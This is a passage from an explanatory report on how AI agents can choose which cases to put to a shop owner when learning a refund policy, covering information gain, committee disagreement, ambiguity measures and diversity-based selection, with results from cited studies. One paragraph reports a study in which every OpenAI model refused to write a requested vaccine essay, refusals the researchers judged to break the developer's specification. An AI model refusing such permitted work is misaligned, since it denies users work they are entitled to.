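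The film experiment is closer to the refund problem because it is about preferences. Another model wrote 200 taste profiles from real people's film ratings, and a language model played each person. After up to five questions, the program recommended ten films, which the simulated person scored from 1 to 5. BED-LLM's advantage over direct prompting was clearest when the questions and answers came from different kinds of model. Choosing questions by answer entropy alone was no better than direct prompting. The researchers explain this with questions like "What's your favourite ice cream?", whose answer is hard to guess but irrelevant to films.

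Earlier systems omitted the leftover term because they assumed that each hypothesis fixes the answer. The gain then equals the entropy of the answer, and the best yes-or-no question splits the hypotheses evenly. Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, tried this on 150 simulated shopping tasks in which GPT-4 had to work out which of ten products a customer wanted. GPT-4 did better after three questions with the rule than after four with direct prompting.

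In *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) prove the even-split result for any number of possible answers. A question with $n$ possible answers can provide at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so four options can provide twice as much information as two. But someone has to read the options, and Kobalczyk and colleagues argue that a few answers with an even split are a good compromise.

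Choosing from five candidate questions by estimated gain beat letting the model choose, both in a ten-question guessing game with 15 animals and on 48 programming tasks. In the programming tasks, each question was a test case, such as what a function should return for a given input. The programming results are the cleaner evidence, because each candidate solution's answer came from running it rather than from the model's estimate. However, the advantage was smaller for more capable models.

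Two tests from 2026 qualify these results. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) ran BED-LLM on two small models, with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*. With the larger model, BED-LLM did substantially worse than direct prompting at guessing animals, whereas Choudhury and colleagues had never seen it do worse than direct prompting. Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues also trained the models to ask informative questions by rewarding expected information gain. The trained models beat BED-LLM in two of four settings and cost less than a twenty-fifth as much to run, but BED-LLM did better on plants with the larger model.

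The other test shows how much it matters to allow for wrong or ambiguous answers. *CA-BED* (Arnould, Aziz and colleagues, 2026) took a method that eliminates hypotheses inconsistent with an answer and changed it to lower their probabilities instead, with a matching change to when it stopped. The method's success rate in 20 Questions rose from 60% to 90%, but games averaged about 13 questions instead of seven. On murder mysteries with five suspects, where the evidence is less clear, the same change raised success only from 29% to 33%.

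Language models answered the questions in all the guessing and preference tests, so none of these numbers measures how a tired shop owner would respond. Most of the models that asked the questions are now old, and if the trend that Kobalczyk and colleagues saw has continued, a current model would gain less than 37 points. The case for subtracting the leftover entropy is stronger than the case for any particular number, because the subtraction requires nothing extra and removes an obvious mistake.

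### Information that changes decisions

Expected information gain treats all uncertainty about the readings as equally important. The shop owner presumably cares about getting refunds right, and some differences between readings hardly affect any refunds.

In an unusual hypothetical shop, 79.9% of refund requests raise no doubts, 0.1% are late but otherwise fine, and 20% have all three problems. The eight policies are still equally likely and the owner never errs. Asking about case B would yield one bit of information and asking about case D 0.54 bits, so the agents would ask about B. But the policies that B separates disagree directly over only 0.1% of requests. The owner's verdict on B has a 50% chance of differing from what the agents would have done, so they expect it to change 0.05% of decisions.

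The agents currently refuse requests like D because seven of the eight policies prohibit them. There is a one-in-eight chance that the owner approves. If so, the agents change their decision on 20% of all requests, so the expected change is 2.5% of requests. D scores about 50 times as high as B on this measure.

*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme example from statistics, in which a sequence of measurements brings unlimited information about an unknown curve but almost none about the part anyone wants to predict. The paper also reports that choosing by information about the model can do worse than choosing at random. A larger pool contains more obscure items, and the rule picks them more often. A refund agent that invents its own cases could have the same problem, because it can always invent a stranger request.

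Their alternative is the expected predictive information gain. Let $x^*$ be a future case, drawn at random from those the agents will have to decide, and $v^*$ the owner's verdict on it. Then

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x^*}\Big[ H[P(v^* \mid x^*)] - \sum_v P(v \mid x)\, H[P(v^* \mid x^*, v, x)] \Big]$$

This is the average fall in uncertainty about the verdict on a future request. *Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to David MacKay, who proposed it in 1992 under another name. *When, Where, How* (2026) applies it to models that make predictions from tables of data. Its version is zero for a given future case exactly when no possible answer would change the prediction.

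The agents can draw $x^*$ from the request log even if they ask about a synthesised case. This is useful because they can learn from the log which requests matter, while a synthesised case can still be the clearest way to ask. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that choosing cases by this rule led to better predictions than choosing them by ordinary information gain across a range of datasets, especially when much of the pool was irrelevant.

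The expected value of information goes a step further and counts only changes in what the agents do. If $d$ is a policy the agents could adopt and $U(d)$ is how good it would be for the owner, then

$$\mathrm{EVOI}(x) = \sum_v P(v \mid x)\, \max_d \mathbb{E}[U(d) \mid v, x] \;-\; \max_d \mathbb{E}[U(d)]$$

The last term is the expected result of the best policy given what the agents know now. The sum is the expected result if they first hear the verdict and then choose the best policy. In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020) prefer this measure for recommending products because often only a small part of the available information affects the recommendation.

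In the unusual shop, the three measures compare as follows, with the expected value of information counted as the share of wrong decisions prevented.

| | B: late | D: all three problems |
|---|---|---|
| Expected information gain | 1 bit | 0.54 bits |
| Expected predictive information gain | 0.03 bits | 0.11 bits |
| Expected value of information | 0.05% of decisions | 2.5% of decisions |

The predictive gain is about four times higher for D than for B, not 50 times, because a verdict on B also bears on requests like D. Approval of B raises the chance that the owner would approve D from 12.5% to 25%, and refusal lowers it to zero. This improves the agents' predictions, but they would refuse D either way, so the improvement adds nothing to the expected value of information.

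The choice of rule doesn't always matter. In the ordinary shop from earlier, with 2,000 requests a month, a verdict on B would prevent an expected 35 wrong decisions a month, and a verdict on D would prevent 25. All three rules would pick B over D.

To use the expected value of information properly, the agents also need to know how bad each mistake is. Counting wrong decisions treats refusing an honest customer and paying a dishonest one as equally bad. Many owners would disagree, and how they weigh the two is part of what the agents are trying to learn. The predictive gain doesn't need these weights, so the agents have good reason to start with it and switch to the expected value of information once the owner has said how bad each mistake is.

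### Looking beyond the next question

All these rules are greedy, meaning they score each case only by what its own verdict is expected to reveal. For the eight refund policies, a greedy rule does as well as any plan, because each of the three questions halves the list.

Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, show how to calculate the best possible plan when answers are always right. If $S$ is the set of remaining readings and $S_v$ the part of it that predicts verdict $v$, the smallest expected number of further questions is

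$$C(S) = \min_x \Big( 1 + \sum_v \frac{|S_v|}{|S|}\, C(S_v) \Big)$$

with $C(S) = 0$ when one reading is left. A greedy rule may choose an even split now that leaves two groups which the remaining cases can't divide well. A slightly uneven first split can then need fewer questions overall. The researchers used this calculation to grade seven language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose the questions themselves from a fixed list. The models made steady progress but asked more questions than the best plan. All seven are more than a year old, so newer ones may have closed some of the gap.

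The expected value of information can fail more badly. Suppose the only refunds left to decide are late requests with no photo. Two of the eight policies approve them, so the agents refuse and expect to be wrong 25% of the time. They could ask the owner about a late request that has a photo. If the owner refuses it, the agents carry on refusing, now with certainty. If the owner approves it, the chance that they should approve a late request with no photo rises to 50%, so refusing is still as good as approving. Either way their decision needn't change, so the question has a value of zero. Asking about a prompt request with no photo also has a value of zero. But asking both questions would remove every error.

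Here the agents could avoid this problem by asking directly about a late request with no photo. When no single case settles the matter, they should score pairs of questions before concluding that nothing is worth asking. Ordinary information gain is less prone to this mistake because it gives the first of those questions a full bit.

Arnould and colleagues look two questions ahead. Their program builds a tree of possible questions, answers and follow-up questions, then works backwards from the uncertainty at the end of each branch. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of steps. With three candidate questions and two answers, looking two steps ahead means checking 36 branches. With 15 candidates, it means checking 900, and a third step raises that to 27,000. Reusing the answer estimates keeps the number of calls to the language model much lower.

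Their program solved 46% of the murder mysteries, against 29% for the method that eliminates hypotheses. Both looked two steps ahead, so the difference isn't evidence for looking ahead. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) instead moves the work of looking ahead into training, by rewarding a model for its expected information gain over several questions.

Even looking one question ahead can take a lot of computation when there are many options. Vendrov and colleagues point out that a shop with millions of products has far too many possible pairs to score, so their method searches among imaginary products and then finds the nearest real ones. The refund agents have at most a few dozen kinds of request, so they can look two questions ahead, and probably three.

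Agents that want several verdicts at once face a separate problem, because the cases with the highest individual scores may be near-duplicates.

### Whether a question is worth the owner's time

Kobalczyk and colleagues define a question's usefulness as its expected information gain minus the burden of answering it. In their experiments they treated every question as equally burdensome, so burden didn't affect which one they chose. In practice, a case that takes ten seconds to judge should rank above a slightly more informative one that takes five minutes.

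Dutta and colleagues' rule for a single question is to ask only if the information gain is larger than $\lambda$ times the effort the question takes, where $\lambda$ converts effort into bits. Few owners could say how many minutes a bit is worth. Using the expected value of information avoids this problem, because the agents can measure both the benefit of asking and the effort in money.

Suppose the unusual shop receives 2,000 requests a month, each wrong decision costs it $10, and the owner values the time spent on each question at $15. A verdict on case D prevents an expected 50 wrong decisions in the first month, which saves $500. A verdict on B prevents one a month, so it pays for itself only if the policy stays in force for at least two months. The agents therefore need to know how long they will use an answer, as well as how many requests it affects.

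Dutta and colleagues tested a version of the trade-off on 24 product descriptions, with simulated answers about the style the user wanted. An agent that asked up to two questions met the requirements in 37.5% of cases, compared with 4% for one that asked none. The automatic check covered format and length but not tone, so they set the agent to give tone much less weight.

Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study when an assistant does best to ask nothing. Their model has two types of user with opposite preferences on $n$ yes-or-no matters. On each matter, a user departs from their type with probability $p$. The assistant asks about some matters and guesses the rest, losing a point for each question and each wrong guess.

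With ten matters and equally common types, an assistant that asks nothing gets half of them wrong and scores 5. If it asks one question and $p$ is 0.1, it can infer most of the rest and scores 7.4. If $p$ is 0.4, the answer reveals little about the other nine, and the score falls to 4.7. A question is worth asking when the answer generalises. An owner who is lenient about late returns may well be lenient about missing photos too, in which case the assistant can use one verdict to decide both.

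When 90% of users belong to one type, asking nothing can be best at any value of $p$, because guessing the common type is usually right. Users of the rare type then almost always get the wrong result. If the refund agents take their starting probabilities from other shops, an owner who is more generous than most would gain a lot from a question that doesn't seem worth asking on average.

Park and colleagues also used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, and deducted 0.3 points for each question. Asking four questions gave the best average result, and asking all ten was best once they gave enough weight to the worst-served users. The average didn't improve until the third question, so an agent that asked a question only if its own benefit outweighed the deduction would have asked none.

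## Choosing cases on which plausible readings disagree

To calculate expected information gain, the agents need a probability for every verdict under every reading, and a language model may estimate these probabilities badly. The agents could more simply check whether the readings that are still possible predict different verdicts on a case.

### Asking wherever two readings differ

*Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) bases a selection rule on this check. *Binary Classification* (Cano, Rafieian and colleagues, 2018), a set of lecture notes, presents it as a loop. For the shop, the loop would run as follows.

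1. Take the next request that comes in.
2. If any two surviving readings predict different verdicts on it, show it to the owner, then drop every reading that predicted the wrong one.
3. If all the surviving readings agree, follow their verdict without asking.

Case A, which has nothing doubtful about it, never reaches the owner. Case B, the late request, reaches the owner because four of the eight policies would approve it and four would refuse it. Case D, the request with all three problems, also reaches the owner, even though only one policy would approve it. The rule treats B and D the same, so the owner sees whichever arrives first.

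This can waste questions. Suppose the owner overlooks nothing and the agents first receive D, then the three kinds of request with two problems, then the three kinds with one. Each refusal rules out only one policy, so the agents need seven verdicts, compared with three if they halve the list each time. Such an unlucky order is rare. If the seven doubtful kinds arrive in random order and the eight policies are equally likely, the agents need about 3.3 verdicts on average. In this shop the average would probably be closer to three, because requests with only one problem are the most common.

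The rule also relies on the owner never giving a wrong verdict. A single mistake can permanently remove the correct reading, as it can with BED-LLM's filter.

### Query by committee

Query by committee, which Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky proposed in 1992, favours cases that split the readings more evenly. *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 2011; first published in 1999) describes a simple version in which the learner draws two readings at random from those that fit the answers so far, and asks about a case only if the two disagree. Two readings drawn this way disagree about case B half the time and about case D only 22% of the time (2 × 1/8 × 7/8), so B is more than twice as likely to reach the owner.

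With a larger committee, the agents can score each case by how evenly the votes split. If the committee has $k$ members, there are $m$ possible verdicts, and $V(v,x)$ members vote for verdict $v$ on case $x$, the vote entropy is

$$D(x) = -\frac{1}{\log \min(k,m)} \sum_v \frac{V(v,x)}{k} \log \frac{V(v,x)}{k}$$

The score is 0 when all committee members agree and 1 when their votes split as evenly as possible. With all eight policies as the committee, case A scores 0, B scores 1 and D scores 0.54. These scores equal the expected information gains for an owner who never errs.

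The two measures differ when the members are unsure. In Argamon-Engelson and Dagan's example, four committee members estimate how often coins of different colours land heads. For red coins, their estimates are 55%, 55%, 60% and 60%. They all vote for heads, so the vote entropy is 0, even though nobody can predict the next flip with much confidence. For blue coins, the estimates are 45%, 45%, 55% and 55%, so the votes split evenly and the vote entropy is 1. Counting votes therefore distinguishes disagreement between members from uncertainty they all share.

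But it also treats a weak opinion like a strong one. One flip of a blue coin hardly helps to tell 45% from 55%, with an expected information gain of less than 0.01 bits. A refund request that divided the readings this narrowly would score as high as case B but teach the agents almost nothing. If the committee members' confidence is available, the agents should use it.

The weight of each member's vote should also change as verdicts come in. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) studies how to find the best of many language models for a task when people can supply only a few correct answers. Through several approximations to expected information gain, it derives a rule that picks the question on which the models' answers differ most, giving more weight to pairs of models that are both likely to be the best. On all 23 datasets,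 this rule needed fewer answers from people than any alternative tested, including two committee methods. For refunds, the equivalent is to weight each reading's vote by its current probability, so that a reading at 2% can't make a case look divisive.

### Giving the same text to several readers

The agents can use a committee without a finished list of readings. They can give the owner's sentence to several language models, or to one model playing several people, and have each of these readers decide the same requests. Where the readers disagree on a request, the sentence probably doesn't settle how to decide it.

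Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, use this idea to measure how ambiguous a policy is. Their method, DELTA, can run entirely on language models:

1. GPT-5 receives two policies on the same topic and writes cases that comply with one and, if possible, violate the other.
2. GPT-5 also invents readers in opposed pairs, such as a university administrator and a student activist, and a model expands each into a paragraph about what that person values.
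3. Gemini 2.5 Flash plays each reader and answers two questions about every case: does the policy permit this, and does the policy prohibit it?
4. The two answers become one number, $x$. It is 1 if the policy permits the case and doesn't prohibit it, 0 if the reverse is true, and 0.5 if the reader answers yes to both questions or no to both.

Asking two questions can reveal that a policy doesn't cover a case. For example, "Students cannot use AI for their homework" neither prohibits a student from using AI to quiz herself nor clearly permits it.

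Step 1 is a good way to generate refund cases. Suppose two of the written rules are "refund late returns if the courier was slow" and "refund late returns from regular customers". A first-time customer whose parcel got stuck at the depot would get a refund under the first rule but not the second.

If $\bar{x}$ is the average of $x$ over all the readers, two verdicts drawn at random conflict with probability $2\bar{x}(1-\bar{x})$. This is the same calculation that gave 50% for case B and 22% for case D. It can't exceed one half, so Dong and colleagues double it to get a score between 0 and 1, which splits exactly into two parts:

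$$4\bar{x}(1-\bar{x}) \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{4}{\ell}\sum_{k=1}^{\ell} x_k(1-x_k)}_{\text{indecision within readers}} \;+\; \underbrace{4s^2}_{\text{disagreement between readers}}$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of readers, $x_k$ is reader $k$'s number, and $s^2$ is the variance of those numbers. A policy's DELTA score is the average over all its cases.

The table treats the eight refund policies as the readers. None of them covers case E, the lost parcel, so each gives it 0.5.

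| Case | Indecision within readers | Disagreement between readers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: nothing doubtful | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: late | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D: all three problems | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| E: lost parcel | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Cases B and E both get the highest possible score, B because every reader is certain but half of them are wrong, and E because no reader can tell what the policy implies. Only B is worth showing to the owner as it stands, because a verdict on E wouldn't rule out any policies. Dong and colleagues didn't design DELTA for choosing cases, and agents that use it this way should therefore rank cases by how much the readers disagree rather than by the total score.

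The indecision is still useful, because it shows that the list has no readings that cover lost parcels. Expected information gain gave case E a zero, so the agents had no reason to think about lost parcels again. With a high score for indecision, they know to write readings that do cover lost parcels, such as "always refund them" and "refund them unless the courier has a signature". Those readings disagree, so the next lost parcel is worth asking about.

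### How well simulated readers match people

Dong and colleagues tested their simulated readers against people. They wrote 20 university policies on free speech, from very vague to very precise, and took 20 cases from real campus controversies. Each policy went to 30 American adults, split equally among Democrats, Republicans and independents. The simulated and human scores ranked the policies in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match.

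That is moderate agreement on one topic. The comparison used real cases, so it doesn't test the case-writing step. Nobody has yet shown that the cases GPT-5 writes to separate two policies are the ones people disagree about.

The alternatives did worse. A model's direct ratings of how ambiguous each policy was matched the human scores only weakly, and asking it to imagine how much people would disagree also did poorly. In a separate test, Dong and colleagues wrote ten policies that sounded vague but that readers would apply in the same way, and ten that sounded concrete but that readers would apply differently. DELTA ranked the first group as the ten least ambiguous, while the direct ratings came out in nearly the reverse order. They designed the test to expose the weakness of direct ratings, so the size of the failure isn't surprising. It is still a good reason to have a model decide some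 refunds and see where the decisions differ, rather than ask it which refund rules are unclear.

The committee needn't be large. The ranking of the free-speech policies from 10 cases and 10 simulated readers had an average correlation of 0.87 with the ranking from all 20 cases and 30 readers. For the shop's eight kinds of request, ten readers would make 80 decisions, which a model can produce in minutes. This result compares a small simulated committee with a large one and doesn't show that either behaves like the owner.

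### Why readers disagree about the same rules

Plausible readings disagree partly because rules contain vague words. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025; journal version 2026) adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models and had five open-weight models judge whether real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. The researchers measured disagreement by the entropy of the five judgements. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the share of conversations with a dissent was over 85%.

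Rules that are each clear can also conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had language models look at people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers and write principles to explain them. They then had a language model pick the better answer in two ways, either by reading the whole list of principles at once or by applying each principle separately and taking the majority result. The two methods picked the same answer only 73% of the time, because the lists had no rule for which principle should win in a conflict. Filtering out weak principles and rewriting others raised agreement to 78%.

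The refund agents would have the same problem with "be generous to regular customers" and "refuse a fourth refund in one year". Both rules are clear, but they conflict when a regular customer requests a fourth refund within a year. The owner's decision on one such request would show which rule takes priority, at least in similar cases.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts like this on a much larger scale. A model specification is a document that sets out how a company's models should behave. The researchers took pairs of values, such as following the task and serving the business, from a list of 3,307 and had language models write requests that forced a choice between them. Twelve models from four companies answered over 300,000 of these requests. Another model scored each answer from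 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value, and the researchers used the spread of the scores to measure disagreement. Zhang and colleagues relate this method to query by committee.

They then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published specification. All five models' answers were flagged as breaking or possibly breaking the specification in 9.7% of the scenarios where the models disagreed most, compared with 0.7% of those where they disagreed least. When five very different answers all fail, the problem is probably in the specification itself. In one example, the instruction to assume the user has good intentions conflicted with the safety restrictions, so helping and refusing each broke a rule.

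The exact percentages depend on who judges. Three language models decided by majority whether an answer complied, and any two of them agreed only 68–77% of the time. When one judge's objection was enough to count an answer as noncompliant, the 9.7% became 49.4%. Still, this is the best evidence that disagreement between models can reveal faults in a written instruction at a scale no principal could match by reading.

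In other scenarios, the models disagreed even though all their answers complied. For example, they all refused to explain how to build weapons for self-defence, but only some suggested safer ways to stay protected. Two refund agents could both refuse a late return while only one offers store credit. If the readers can choose only between approve and refuse, the agents will miss this difference, so the readers should say exactly what they would offer.

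When agents find a disagreement, they may be able to remove it themselves by rewording the rule, but He et al. acknowledge that more consistent judgements need not match what the rule's author intended. He et al. reworded five rules, which cut the entropy sharply. One rule said that a response must discourage and oppose torture and other cruelty. The new version said only that a response must not promote or condone them, and its entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. But a response that doesn't mention torture at all arguably breaks the old rule and clearly satisfies the new one. Similarly, refund agents could get perfect agreement by changing "be generous" to "refund everything within 30 days", without finding out what the owner wants.

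### When the whole committee is wrong

A committee's biggest weakness is that its members may all make the same mistake, as the eight policies did over worn swimwear. Suppose the supplier reimburses the shop for every broken lamp, so the owner is happy to refund lamps without a photo. A model couldn't infer this from the owner's sentence. If every member refuses the refund, the agents will refuse it too and treat the matter as settled.

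Adding members to the committee helps only if their mistakes are independent. Suppose each of five members gets a kind of request wrong 20% of the time. All five are wrong together 0.03% of the time if they err independently, but 20% of the time if they share the same misconception, and adding more members who share it doesn't lower that rate.

Language models share some tendencies. He and colleagues compared each model's normal judgements with those it made when told to read a rule narrowly or broadly. On average, all five models leaned towards the broad reading. Zhang and colleagues found a case in which all the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The researchers judged that the refusals broke the specification, which required models to present any point on a spectrum of opinion. A search for disagreement among the models would have missed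 this case, whether or not the researchers were right.

Cohn and colleagues had already seen an extreme form of this in 1994, using a single neural network instead of a committee. They trained it to recognise two separate regions, requesting labels for points where its output was uncertain. The first random examples happened to include none from inside one of the regions. The network confidently classified that whole area as empty, so the area was still unexplored after ten rounds of queries.

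### Varying the committee

The most obvious remedy is to use models from different developers. Clifford and colleagues found that when two different models applied the same principle and both rated it relevant, they favoured the same answer 72% of the time. A single model favoured the same answer 80.5% of the time when it repeated the task. Mixing models therefore adds variety, but a single model's rate of disagreement with itself is already about 70% of the rate between different models.

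The agents should therefore show each case to each reader several times and use the share of approvals as $x_k$. DELTA's formula then counts a reader's inconsistency as indecision, and the disagreement between readers is less likely to be noise.

If five models all lean towards broad readings, comparing them can miss disagreements with narrower readings, so a different kind of variety is needed. He et al. wrote 12 instructions based on the principles judges use to interpret laws, such as sticking to the literal words or following the rule's purpose. With these, a single model can act as 12 readers. Their exploratory tests suggest that four of the instructions produce most of the variation. For the shop, one reader could take "don't be exploited" to cover only proven fraud, and another to cover any customer who costs more than they bring in.

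Simulated people can differ in what they value as well as in how they interpret words. Dong and colleagues found that telling a model to take on an identity and give a verdict produced a narrow range of answers, so they added the paragraph about values. A refund committee might include a loyal customer, a fraud investigator, an accountant and someone who once lost a shop to chargebacks. The 0.48 correlation is some evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the opposed pairs contribute.

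Readers can also look at different facts. *Selective sampling with redundant views* describes co-testing, which trains separate learners on separate sets of attributes and asks about examples on which they disagree. One refund agent could see only the customer's history and another only the item, the photo and the dates. If the history suggests a refund and the other facts don't, the owner's verdict shows which matters more in that case. This works properly only when each set of facts is enough to decide most requests, and a customer's history may not be.

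Cohn and colleagues' own remedy was to make the committee's members differ as much as possible. Their learner keeps the narrowest and the broadest hypotheses that fit every answer so far, and queries cases on which the two differ. In the shop, the two hypotheses start as the policy that overlooks nothing and the policy that overlooks everything, which disagree on all seven doubtful kinds of request. If the owner refuses case B, the most generous policy left overlooks only missing photos and frequent refunds. It differs from the strictest policy on the three kinds of request that are still open.

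The agents can do the same with written rules by asking a model for the strictest and the most generous policy that fit every verdict so far. The most generous policy would refund lamps without a photo, so the agents would ask the owner about them even though no ordinary reader had thought to refund them. But extreme policies disagree about many requests, most of which any sensible owner would decide the same way. It makes sense to use the extremes to find possible questions, then rank those by how much the more plausible readings disagree, keeping a few places for requests on which only the extremes disagree.

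These studies show that different models, instructions and personas produce different verdicts, which a committee needs in order to find cases its members disagree on. None of the studies measured whether a more varied committee learned more about what a particular person wanted. An owner who has time for 20 verdicts could test this by judging 10 cases the committee disagrees on and 10 it considers settled. If the owner overrules the committee on several of the settled cases, its members share a blind spot.

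## Choosing varied cases when only a few can be shown

Expected information gain and committee votes both depend on the readings. Before the owner has judged any cases, those readings are guesses based on one sentence, so a high score may reflect the guesses more than the owner's intent. A program that learns from verdicts alone, with no list of readings, starts with even less information. After two or three verdicts, it can predict almost nothing, and its uncertainty scores are close to noise. Researchers call this the cold-start problem.

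Diversity rules avoid the problem because they can choose cases using only the pool and a measure of how similar two cases are, without any readings or verdicts.

### Typical cases

TypiClust, a rule from Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, shows the most typical case of each group:

1. Convert every case into an embedding, the list of numbers that represents its meaning.
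2. Sort the pool into as many groups as there are cases already judged plus cases to show now. This guarantees enough groups that contain no judged case.
3. Take the largest of those unjudged groups and show the most typical case from each.

A case is typical if many others lie close to it. If $N_K(x)$ is the set of the $K$ cases nearest to $x$, then

$$\text{Typicality}(x) = \Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{x_i \in N_K(x)} \lVert x - x_i \rVert\Big)^{-1}$$

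Hacohen and colleagues used $K = 20$. In their tests, accuracy fell when they chose a random case from each group instead of a typical one. It also fell when they chose typical cases without grouping, which produced near-copies of one another.

In the shop, the three largest groups of doubtful cases are late requests, fourth refunds and missing photos. With three questions, TypiClust would ideally show one case from each group. Those three cases also identify the right policy among the eight, even though TypiClust uses no information about the policies to choose them.

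### Cases that cover the pool

Core-set selection (Sener and Savarese, 2017, *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*) tries to keep every case close to one the owner has judged. The usual method is to repeatedly show the case farthest from all those judged so far. Sener and Savarese justified this by showing that, under certain assumptions, reducing the largest distance between any case and its nearest judged case also reduces the largest possible gap between the model's error on the judged cases and its error on the whole pool.

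The trouble is that the farthest case is often a freak. In a refund log it might be a complaint written in verse. Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, illustrate this with 600 points, from which core-set selection picked five outliers. Their alternative, ProbCover, fixes a radius and repeatedly shows the case with the most uncovered cases inside it. They prove that if the agents give each request the verdict of the nearest judged case, then

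$$\text{error} \le (1 - \text{coverage}) + (1 - \text{purity})$$

Coverage is the share of requests within the radius of a judged case. Purity is the share of requests that would get the same verdict as all their neighbours within the radius. In the shop, one case from each of the three largest doubtful groups might cover 160 of the 200 doubtful requests, or 80%. If purity is 90%, the error on doubtful requests is at most 20% + 10% = 30%. A wider radius raises coverage but lowers purity. *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning* (Bae, Noh and Sutherland, 2024) makes the choice of radius less critical by letting similarity fade gradually with distance.

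Core-set selection's guarantee is of little use in practice. Equilbey (2026) tested it on two pools of handwritten digits in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?* The original guarantee could be informative only after every image had a label. Even a tighter version could not rule anything out until core-set selection had labelled 54% of one pool and about 90% of the other. Choosing images to reduce the average distance to a labelled one, instead of the largest distance, gave better accuracy than random selection on both pools, but made little difference on a third, artificial pool whose categories overlapped.

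### When similar wording hides different stakes

All of these rules assume that similar cases deserve the same verdict. But the messages about the late mug and the late coat may differ only in the item and the price, so an embedding will probably put them close together. The agents will then show one and apply its verdict to the other, even if the principal would have decided them differently. An embedding may also put a furious page-long email and a polite one-liner about the same late mug far apart, and the agents would then waste a question by showing both.

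Yehuda and colleagues' way of setting the radius would not detect the problem with the mug and the coat. They estimate purity without labels, by grouping the embeddings and assuming each group has a single verdict. If the embedding does not reflect price, neither do the groups, and the estimated purity still looks acceptable.

A program could learn a better measure of similarity from verdicts, but it would need far more than an owner who judges 20 cases can supply. On one of Equilbey's pools, features learned from 1,000 labelled images gave purer neighbourhoods than every measure that used no labels, but features learned from 100 did not. It is more practical for the agents to list the facts that might matter, such as the price, days late, evidence, refund history and any injury, and measure similarity on those.

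This also reduces the main weakness of diversity rules, which can use up questions on variety that doesn't affect the verdict. If the agents group all 2,000 raw requests by wording, the ten largest groups may be ten products whose typical requests raise no doubts. The owner approves all ten, and all eight policies remain equally likely. *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models* (2026) warns that a first set with too many examples of one category can also bias later choices. The agents should therefore group the doubtful requests separately and show only a few of the other 1,800.

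### Combining diversity with uncertainty

BADGE, from Ash, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, looks for cases that are both uncertain and different from one another. For a model that puts weights on features, it works like this:

1. Ask for verdicts on some random cases and fit the weights.
2. For every other case, predict the verdict and pretend that the prediction is correct.
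3. Calculate the gradient, which shows how strongly and in what direction that verdict would change the weights. With two possible verdicts it is $g(x) = (p - \hat{y})\,\phi(x)$, where $p$ is the predicted chance of approval and $\hat{y}$ is 1 for a predicted approval and 0 for a refusal.
4. Pick cases at random, one by one, favouring those whose gradients are far from any already picked. The chance is proportional to the squared distance.
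5. Show the whole batch, refit the weights and repeat from step 2.

If the model gives approval a 50% chance, the multiplier $p - \hat{y}$ has size 0.5. At 95% it is only 0.05, so the gradients of confident cases are all close together near zero, and BADGE rarely picks more than one of these cases. Two late lamps have nearly the same gradient, so picking one makes BADGE unlikely to pick the other.

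BADGE can't choose the opening questions because it needs a fitted model. Ash and colleagues started with 100 random labels, five times as many as a shop owner might answer in total. Agents with written rules have no weights to fit, but they can adapt the method by describing each case as the list of verdicts that the readings predict for it. Two cases then count as similar if every reading predicts the same verdict for both, even if the product or the customer's tone differs. This measure misses any difference that all the readings miss, so it suits later questions better than the opening ones.

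### Typical cases early, unusual cases late

Hacohen and colleagues argued in 2022 that small and large budgets need opposite strategies. Their theory divides the cases into an easy region, containing a share $p$ of them, and a hard region. A separate learner handles each. With $m_1$ labels in the easy region and $m_2$ in the hard one, the error in their main example is

$$p\,e^{-m_1} + (1-p)\,e^{-\alpha m_2}, \qquad p = 0.8,\ \alpha = 0.1$$

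At first, a label in the easy region reduces the error 40 times as fast as one in the hard region (0.8 against 0.2 × 0.1), but the easy region soon has little error left to remove. If labels arrive in proportion to the regions' sizes, then after about 4.7 labels, another label reduces the error faster in the hard region.

They then tested the idea on photographs. With one to ten labels per category in each round, TypiClust beat every other method, and the uncertainty rules did no better than random selection. With large budgets, the uncertainty rules beat TypiClust. One system that also learned from unlabelled images reached 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, using ten labelled images chosen by TypiClust.

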